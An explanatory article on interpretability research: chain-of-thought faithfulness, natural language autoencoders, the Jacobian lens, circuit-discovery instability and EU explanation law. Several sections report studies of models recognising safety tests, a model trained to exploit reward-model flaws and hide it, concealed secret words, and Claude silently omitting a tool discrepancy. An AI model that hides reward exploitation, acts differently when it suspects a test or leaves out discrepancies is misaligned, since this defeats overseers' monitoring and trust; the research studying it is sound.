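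An indirect effect is hard to interpret when the text includes its conclusion. If *t*<sub>h</sub> contains the words "so the answer is C", the model may just copy the C. The text would then affect the answer even if the argument before those words had no effect.

Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge another weakness in their paper. They used a language model to decide which texts mentioned the hint. Its labels matched people's on 80% of texts, because most texts do not mention the hint and the model usually classified those correctly. But it found only 31% of the mentions that people found, and only 36% of the texts it flagged contained one. Some texts counted as faithful despite omitting the hint may therefore have mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two measures on texts without any of the hint's words, and their conclusions did not change.

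### What the dispute turns on

The two sides partly measure different things, so a text can pass either side's tests and fail the other's. The hint test checks whether the text reports one known cause of the answer. Replacing the text, unlearning a step and mediation analysis check whether the text, or something in it, affects the answer.

The cosine calculation shows why a text's effect on the answer is not enough to establish that the model reasoned that way. If someone inserted the line "5 × 0.8 = 4" into the same question without the user's suggestion, the model would very probably answer 4. Mediation analysis would find a large indirect effect, and the text would look like a real part of the reasoning. But the model chose the 0.8 to fit the 4, so the text is false as well as incomplete, because it presents the answer as following from a calculation that the model apparently did not do.

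Zaman and Srivastava's evidence shows that when a text omits the hint, this is not enough to conclude, as is common, that the model wrote the text only for show after settling on the answer. They do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful, and they recommend using the hint test alongside other measures.

How much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. If the written reasoning leaves out the professor's opinion, a reader can still check whether the argument for C is sound. But predicting the model's answer when a different professor favours D requires knowing that such opinions can change it. In a medical or legal setting, a reader would usually want both to check the argument and to predict the model's answers.

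Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, although it calls the two measures behind this forecast imperfect proxies.

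## Translating internal activity into words

If a model's written reasoning leaves out the professor's opinion, its activations may still show that the opinion had an effect. But the tools covered so far are poorly suited to finding something nobody expected. A probe detects only the property its trainer chose, and an analyst has to label the features of a sparse autoencoder before anyone can read them. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that turn activations directly into words. One produces several sentences, and the other a ranked list of single words.

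### How a natural language autoencoder works

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together as a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The verbalizer describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor predicts the original activation from that description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation.

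The researchers replace the vector of a placeholder token in the verbalizer's prompt with the activation. An untrained copy responds with nonsense, so they gave both models a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would have to be "thinking about" at each cutoff. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses.

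In the main training, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation *h*, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector *ĥ*. A small change to the reconstructor's weights brings *ĥ* closer to *h*. The verbalizer receives a higher reward when the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² is smaller, so it becomes more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The usual measure of accuracy is the fraction of variance explained:

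FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start alone typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After full training, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions left 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained. Each NLA read only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

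### Why a false description can earn a high reward

Suppose a model has only two activations, one for texts about dogs and one for texts about cats. If the verbalizer always writes "bread" for the first and "rain" for the second, the reconstructor can learn this code and rebuild both activations perfectly. The reward is then as high as possible, although both descriptions are false, and it could be just as high if they were gibberish.

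The warm start and a penalty for moving too far from the word choices the verbalizer learned there keep the descriptions in readable English. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the finished NLAs' descriptions contained a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words, though the descriptions can still be false.

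The AI Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters trained one NLA as usual and another from a warm start in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of each NLA's claims were true of the text Qwen was reading.

| Warm start | Final FVE | True claims after the warm start | True claims after full training |
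|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt the activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many true claims. Training for reconstruction also made the ordinary NLA less truthful than it had been after the warm start, but it did remove useless text. When the experimenters added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every guess, it disappeared within 100 training steps, probably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

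Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of their success. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which concerns the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. A high FVE may therefore depend heavily on the part of the description that is easiest to check and least interesting. The experiment used a small, older model and a fifth of the documents used in Anthropic's version, so the percentages may not apply to larger NLAs.

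### Invented details

Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. According to the same forum post, 64% of its claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about other details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention. Another, of a rhyme about a rabbit, quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

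Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they appeared at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims. They recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method.

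These error rates cover claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Nobody knows the error rate for claims about what the model was doing with the text, and those claims are the reason for using an NLA. The verbalizer is a complete language model, so it can infer things the activation does not contain.

Other researchers are trying to reduce the errors. A forum post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, reports that changing the reward reduced invented claims in one model. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a two-stage method that trains on preferences between descriptions. Rewarding correct facts about the text would not necessarily make claims about the model's processing more accurate.

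On five prediction tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation, Anthropic's NLA descriptions became more informative during training. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on a classification task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a language model with access to the full prompt would probably do well on all five tasks. The results therefore show that training helped, but they do not show that an NLA can find information a reader of the prompt would miss.

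### Signs that Claude recognised a test

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But the NLA's description of one activation included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

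To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response. A language model then checked the descriptions for direct references to an evaluation, and its judgements matched those of two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. They flagged a response if the model found such a reference in at least one of its descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this method flagged 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding, 26% in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had allowed their data to be used for training.

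The percentages depend on the number of tokens sampled. If 1% of descriptions were positive by chance, 39% of responses would have at least one positive among 50. The 26% figure therefore doesn't measure how confident Opus 4.6 was that it was being tested, or exactly how often it suspected a test. In the blackmail test, the method flagged fewer responses than the written reasoning did, partly because 50 random tokens can easily miss a short passage in a long response. The comparison with ordinary conversations is more reliable because both used the same procedure.

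No one can observe directly whether Claude believed it was in a test, so the researchers made three comparisons in which such a belief should become stronger or weaker:

- **Tests and real use.** The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Of 50 internal programming sessions, the method flagged two, both of which were about designing evaluations.
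- **Steering.** The researchers derived a direction from a prompt that described a test and a matched prompt that did not. Adding it raised the rate in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to resemble ordinary requests. The rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the changes were small enough to be chance.

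Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that these comparisons do not show that the model holds a belief. The rate would change in the same way if an activation represented only that a prompt looked artificial or was formatted like a benchmark. Their objection applies most clearly to SWE-bench, where some descriptions named the benchmark. A model can recognise a well-known set of problems without concluding anything about its own situation.

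The comparisons show that the descriptions reflect some difference between tests and ordinary use that the written reasoning often leaves out. This is useful to an auditor, whatever the difference represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their measure is not calibrated and recommend using it only to compare evaluations or conditions.

### Cases with a known secret

Researchers can avoid the problem of unobservable beliefs by training a secret into a model. Anthropic gave AI auditors a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

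The verbalizer in this experiment started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained some knowledge of the secret. Its mentions of the flaws could therefore have come from those weights instead of from the activation. This might not matter to an auditor looking for the secret, but it weakens the evidence that NLAs read activations accurately. The results also depended on the layer, as explanations from an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned specific flaws but not the general motive.

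Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models that developers had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and had a natural language autoencoder describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

### Two conflicts in Claude's input

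Two of Anthropic's cases involve conflicting information. In the first, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Its instructions said that the user could not see the tool's output, but also told it to report results accurately.

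The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model processed the problem, and another for numbers ending in 92 was active at the tool's output. Attention carried information from both to the final answer, but more strongly from the first.

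This is a good explanation of a conflict because it identifies both sources and shows which had more influence. The NLA indicated where to look, and the attribution graph supplied most of the evidence. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy at that point, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

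In the second case, a user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations referred to the reward and to both odd and even numbers. The researchers edited these descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty. They then rebuilt the activations from the original and edited descriptions and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and steering with a random vector had less effect.

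The edit did not mention odd numbers as the preferred answer, so steering did more than insert a word for the model to repeat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief that influenced the choice. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the edit has the same effect as adding a sentence about a penalty to the prompt. Such a sentence could change the answer even if the original description was wrong about why the model chose an even number. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

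In a similar experiment, the result depended on the type of edit. While Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme, the description of its activation at the line break mentioned "rabbit". Steering with an edited description that mentioned "mouse" changed the rhyme about half the time, but replacing the activation with one rebuilt from the edited description never changed it. Replacement did work in Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planned rhyme.

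### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's other method, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), calculates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later, without training a second model to write descriptions. It is called the Jacobian lens because it uses a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that each measure how much a small change in one number affects another.

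For layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a small change to an activation would change the residual stream in the final layer, at the same token and at every later one. They average the results over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix, *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>. The scores for all the words in the vocabulary are then

*W* · norm(*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> *h*)

where *h* is the activation, norm is the model's usual rescaling step and *W* is its final multiplication. Leaving out *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> gives the logit lens. Averaging over contexts picks out words that the model could use if the occasion arose, as well as those it is about to write. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly".

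In the study's best-known example, the correct answer is eight, the number of legs a spider has. The word "spider" appears in the lens even though the model does not write it. When the researchers replace "spider" with "ant" inside the model, its answer changes from eight to six.

To make such an exchange, the researchers use the direction that the lens assigns to each word, *v*<sub>s</sub> for "spider" and *v*<sub>a</sub> for "ant". If *c*<sub>s</sub> and *c*<sub>a</sub> are the activation's values along these directions, the new activation is

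*h*′ = *h* + (*c*<sub>a</sub> − *c*<sub>s</sub>)(*v*<sub>s</sub> − *v*<sub>a</sub>)

Suppose an activation is (5, 1, 2), where the first two numbers are the values for "spider" and "ant". Swapping these values gives (1, 5, 2). Real word directions overlap, so the calculation first has to separate their values. Since the edit inserts "ant" and not "six", the later layers must have used "ant" to find the new answer. This is stronger evidence than seeing "spider" in the list.

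### How much the lens covers

The method covers only a small part of the model's internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each activation with a combination of word directions, usually no more than 25. These combinations, which they call the J-space, never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer. In roughly the first third of the network, the words were mostly uninterpretable. The basic method also misses concepts that take more than one token to write.

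The J-space holds a small share of each concept's variation but has a large effect on what the model can report. The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then replaced it with another item by swapping either the part of each concept inside the J-space (typically 6% to 7% of its variation) or the much larger part outside. With both edits scaled to the same size, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the inside part and 5% when they swapped the outside part.

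Other decisions may not depend on the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model which part of speech would come next in a passage, "adjective" appeared in the lens. When they asked only for the next word, the model still predicted an adjective, but the label did not appear. The model had used the grammatical information without making it available for report, so a word's absence from the lens does not show that the model lacked or ignored the information. Anthropic also reports that Claude could still speak fluently and recall simple facts when researchers blocked the J-space, although it lost more complex abilities. A model might therefore choose between "green" and "purple" for the colour of grass mostly without using the J-space.

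The lens adds some evidence to the dispute about test awareness. During safety evaluations, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing these from the activations could lead to harmful behaviour that was otherwise absent. Whatever these words represent seems to affect the model's behaviour. But "fake" fits Šekrst and Geld's alternative, that the model detects an artificial prompt, at least as well as it fits a belief about being tested.

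The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which the brain makes a few items available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences, and they acknowledge that the J-space lacks several features of the brain's proposed workspace. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions.

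### Missing evidence or conflicting evidence?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not test whether an NLA can distinguish a model that lacks evidence from one with conflicting evidence. The Jacobian lens experiments described above did not compare the two either. In the arithmetic case, for example, nobody compared the rigged tool with one that returned no result.

A related experiment suggests that this distinction might be hard to make with NLAs. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that training never requires the verbalizer to rule out a false alternative. A description can identify an activation but be too imprecise to show which of two similar claims about the activation is true.

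Denamganaï used one released NLA's reconstructor to turn descriptions into vectors, then compared how close each vector was to the original activation. The verbalizer's description was closer than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one false claim inserted, the unaltered description was closer only 60.2% of the time, where chance would be 50%. With 35 such comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this small advantage could be due to chance.

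The test made errors easier to detect in one way, because the reconstructor could compare each description with the real activation, which a human reader cannot do. But Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's own descriptions as true, and they often contain false claims, which could make one more error harder to detect. The inserted claims were also about the conversation, not the model's processing. Still, the NLA did poorly at telling apart descriptions that differed in a single claim, and descriptions of nearly the same prompt could differ only in whether they say "the documents do not give a date" or "the documents give different dates."

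Contradictions in a description don't reliably indicate conflict in the model either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA descriptions sometimes contradict themselves, and the verbalizer can introduce these contradictions. The Jacobian lens has a similar problem. When Sonnet 4.5 silently counted a line of 40 characters, the lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". The text contained no conflicting counts, so the competing numbers probably reflected an imprecise estimate. If the lens showed both 1996 and 1989 for a question about a date, an analyst could not tell from the list alone whether two documents disagreed or the model was guessing.

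A direct test could use matched prompts, like those in *U-Space*. One prompt might contain two documents that give different dates for an event, and the other might contain two documents of the same length that give no date. Judges who had not seen the prompts would try to distinguish them using the NLA's descriptions or the lens's word lists. The researchers could then change "the documents disagree" to "no document gives a date" in the NLA's description of the first prompt, rebuild the activation from the edited text and insert it into the run on that prompt. If the model stopped reporting two dates and began to ask for a source, the description would have captured a difference that the model uses.

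## Two analysts who explain the same model differently

Explanations of a model can contradict each other, just as its data or the descriptions of its activations can. Suppose a regulator asks two competent analysts how a language model completes a certain kind of sentence. They study the same model with the same software, and neither makes an obvious mistake, but one reports that the early layers contribute most to the completion and the other reports that the late layers do.

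Two analysts can explain the same model differently because every analysis involves choices with no single right answer. For example, the method used to fill gaps in a patient's record changed which measurements seemed important. Analysts who look for circuits have to make many more such choices.

### How circuit discovery works

Circuit discovery is the search for a small part of a network that can produce a particular behaviour. The analyst first draws the network as a graph. In a language model, the nodes are the attention heads and the feed-forward block in each layer. An edge connects two nodes if the second reads what the first has added to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 feed-forward blocks and, by one common count, 32,491 edges.

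Analysts often use indirect object identification as a test behaviour. Given the words "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Anna". The analyst prepares a corrupted prompt, for example by replacing the second "Tom" with a third name, so that it is no longer clear who received the drink. The analyst then patches one edge of the original run with its value from the corrupted run. If "Anna" stays about as probable as before, the edge seems unimportant and the analyst removes it. A program called ACDC repeats this edge by edge, and faster methods estimate every edge's effect at once. The remaining edges form the circuit.

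The analyst has to decide what to replace a removed edge with (zero, an average or a value from a corrupted run), how to measure the effect on the answer, and how small an effect to ignore. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a circuit in practical terms, as a sparse part of the network that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. This definition allows a task to have more than one circuit.

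### Many perfect circuits in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's criteria single out one explanation. Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. By analogy, Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same criteria. They used networks small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit.

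One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 explanations of one simple behaviour.

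An even simpler, invented network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. It has two neurons and outputs "yes" if the first neuron's value exceeds the second's by more than 0.2.

| Inputs that are on | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| One | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

One analyst counts any value above 0.5 as a signal, so neuron 1 signals that at least one input is on, and neuron 2 signals that both are. The network answers "yes" when neuron 1 signals and neuron 2 does not. Another analyst uses a cut-off of 0.9 for neuron 1 and 0.1 for neuron 2, so neuron 1 signals that both inputs are on, and neuron 2 signals that at least one is. The two explanations give the neurons opposite roles, but both fit every row of the table.

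Activation patching can settle this case. If the analysts copy neuron 1's value from the run with both inputs on into the run with one input on, the difference becomes 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the network still outputs "yes". The first explanation predicts this result, while the second predicts "no" because neuron 1 would now signal that both inputs are on.

More than one explanation can pass such tests. Méloux and colleagues also searched their network for neurons that responded to swapped values exactly as either of two candidate XOR algorithms predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

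When Méloux and colleagues widened a network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

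An analyst could choose the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues found that this did not single out one explanation either. They also question whether an analyst should reject an entirely different explanation because its circuit has one more node. They acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why.

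### Thousands of analyses of one model

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much this matters when analysts study a real language model. The study uses GPT-2 small and indirect object identification, and varies seven choices:

- how to score the importance of edges
- what to put in place of a removed edge
- how to corrupt the prompts
- how to evaluate a circuit
- where to set the threshold that determines the circuit's size
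- which version of the prompts to use
- which random sample of prompts to draw

Every option came from published software, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main analysis. One of the seven scoring methods crashed on this task, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the preset standard in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 produced a conclusion.

A fixed program translated each circuit into a standard statement. The statement gives the layers that dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there are nine possible conclusions. Mahale then calculated the flip rate, which is the probability that two different analyses reach different conclusions. If *N* is the number of analyses and *n* is the number that reach a given conclusion, the flip rate is

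*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

where the sum runs over all the conclusions. Suppose ten analyses split into groups of 4, 3 and 3. The sum is 4 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 24, and *N*(*N* − 1) is 10 × 9 = 90. The flip rate is 1 − 24/90, or about 73%.

Mahale's result was almost the same, at 73.2%. The most common conclusion, from 41% of the analyses, was a distributed circuit dominated by early layers. The next most common, from 28%, was a sparse circuit dominated by late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges.

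The table shows how often conclusions differed when Mahale held one choice constant or left circuit size out of the conclusion.

| Comparison | Pairs with different conclusions |
|---|---|
| All choices free to vary | 73.2% |
| Same sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Same version of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Same method of corruption | 70.9% |
| Same size threshold | 70.7% |
| Same method of scoring edges | 70.2% |
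| Same replacement for removed edges | 70.1% |
| Same way of evaluating circuits | 59.4% |
| Conclusion about layers only | 57.3% |
| Conclusion about layers only, circuits of equal size | 27.1% |

Standardising any one choice would therefore solve little, but circuit size made a large difference. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges led to the same conclusion, which, judging by the counts, must have been "early and distributed". "Late and sparse" describes small circuits by definition. When one analyst names early layers and another names late ones, they have often chosen to include different amounts of the network.

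Mahale calls these two conclusions contradictory, and a regulator comparing them would probably agree. But ten edges near the output and a circuit with nearly a third of all the edges could both be part of the same computation. The 27.1% disagreement rate for circuits of equal size is better evidence of real disagreement about location. That average includes the largest circuits, where there was no disagreement. In a closely related calculation, the rate was between 34% and 58% for each circuit size up to 2,000 edges.

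The discovered circuits still contained information. Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes. Among circuits of equal size, the conclusions differed in 27.5% of pairs of discovered circuits and 42.3% of pairs of random ones. The random circuits misleadingly appeared more stable when size was not controlled for, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component and can lead to only one conclusion.

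The study is a preprint by a single author and covers one task in a small model from 2019. Mahale has planned a replication on another small model but has not run it. Another serious limitation is that the discarded combinations were distributed very unevenly across the four ways of evaluating circuits. One kept 3,947 of its 3,960 combinations and another kept only 877, so more than half of the conclusions depend on a single measure. The 73.2% could be quite different for another model, task or mix of measures.

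### Different circuits, one mechanism?

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. They used a copying task, where a model has to continue a sequence such as A B C D … A B C with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition that sampled tokens according to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each condition on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

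Circuit edges found only with tokens from one band generally helped with tokens from the others too. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap activations between bands without disrupting the computation. The circuits had seemed specialised partly because rare tokens produced larger circuits than common ones.

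Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". They attribute it to networks often having several routes for the same information. The program that removes edges has to keep one route and discard another, and small differences between prompts can determine which one it keeps. An analyst who compared only the diagrams would mistake one mechanism for several.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests detected the two mechanisms in all six models where directly removing components had already confirmed them. In the copying task, however, the tests could have missed accuracy advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points. The tests also did not examine individual features inside a component.

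They also examined a common practice in which studies select particular edges but then test the circuit with every outgoing edge of the selected nodes left in place. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges, so a circuit that seems to explain a behaviour may depend heavily on connections missing from its diagram.

Mahale tested whether the GPT-2 circuits were also interchangeable by checking which prompts each one answered correctly on its own. Two circuits agreed, by both being right or both being wrong, on an average of 60% of prompts. Some of this agreement happens by chance. If two unrelated circuits are each right 70% of the time, both are right on 49% of prompts and both are wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

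κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two circuits agreed on 79% of prompts, kappa would be (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015.

This is good evidence that the GPT-2 circuits are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that the model has several mechanisms. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and 51% is barely better than picking one of the two names at random. About a third of the circuits had only ten edges. Circuits with near-chance accuracy will be right on different prompts, however the full model works. Kappa was also close to zero among the accurate circuits, but two circuits could solve the task the same way and still make their few errors on different prompts, for instance because the analysts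 replaced the removed edges with different values.

The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the discovery method fixed and varied the prompts, while Mahale mainly varied the method. A fairer test would use only those of Mahale's circuits that perform the task well, then exchange their edges and activations as Bayat Makou and colleagues did.

Both papers suggest ways to make results more stable. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. Mahale proposes that anyone filing an explanation with a regulator list the defensible settings, run all of them and report the share that support the filed conclusion. The most lenient of Mahale's three standards would require 80% to support it. The regulator would not have to decide which settings are right, but whoever wrote the list could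 influence the result by leaving some out.

### What EU law requires

Mahale's standard statements imitate documents required by the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Companies that develop "high-risk" systems, such as those for assessing credit, must prepare technical documentation for the authorities. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents, beginning with the system's purpose, provider and version. Point 2(b), in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and the relevance of the different parameters. Mahale also cites point 2(e), on technical measures that help people interpret the system's outputs.

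Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people affected by a decision have the right to ask the organisation that used the AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

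One such law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of the AI Act's duties but left the general starting date of 2 August 2026 unchanged.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
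| Technical documentation for AI in products covered by Annex I | Provider | 2 August 2028 |
| Explanation of an individual decision under Article 86 | Organisation using the system | 2 August 2026 |
| Information about an automated decision under the GDPR | Organisation controlling the data | 25 May 2018 |

Article 86 has applied since August, but it refers to high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Systems already on the market before those rules apply are also largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, the exemption covers organisations that use such systems as well as their developers, so many people may not be able to rely on Article 86 yet.

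### A good credit rating and a refusal

The clearest guidance so far comes from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a GDPR case decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

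According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information CK received showed that she had very good credit standing, whereas the actual assessment had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Court of Justice ruled that if the Vienna court confirmed this discrepancy, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain both the discrepancy and how it had reached the result that led to the refusal.

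An expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended giving CK the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the information. The Court of Justice held instead that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company must provide this explanation even if the calculation is complex, but a complex formula would not be enough by itself, and neither would a detailed description of every step.

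The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different personal data. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. In such cases, the company must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

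### Does the law require an account of the mechanism?

Judging an individual decision seems to require less than identifying a circuit. Suppose a neural network refuses a loan to someone with an income of €1,900 a month, but would have accepted the same application with an income of €2,000. Anyone with access to the network can confirm this by running it on both versions of the application. The two analysts who disagree about early and late layers would get the same result, because they are studying the same model.

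Statements of this kind are not unique either, since a different address might also have led to acceptance. But both statements can be true, and the applicant can use either one, whereas "mostly early layers" and "mostly late layers" are conflicting answers to the same question.

The word "actually" still means that an explanation, however simple, has to match the procedure that produced the decision. "Equal weighting" would fail this standard if it could not have led to CK's refusal, however clearly the company had described it. A chatbot's plausible reasons would also fail if they left out the hint that had determined its answer.

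Annex IV may require more, because it concerns a system's general logic instead of one decision. The judgment interprets the GDPR, so it does not settle what "general logic" means in the AI Act. But the wording quoted above does not mention circuits or layers, and a provider might satisfy it by describing the model's design, its training objective and the influence of its inputs. Mahale calls interpretability research the obvious source for such documentation, but gives no example of a company that has filed a circuit. The instability would become a practical legal problem only if companies or regulators began to rely on circuits.

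Mahale also translated the circuits into statements telling affected people which part of the input mattered most. Even in the simplest version, with only two possible conclusions, the statements differed in 39.5% of pairs. A company making such a statement could avoid much of this uncertainty by changing the input directly and observing the decision.

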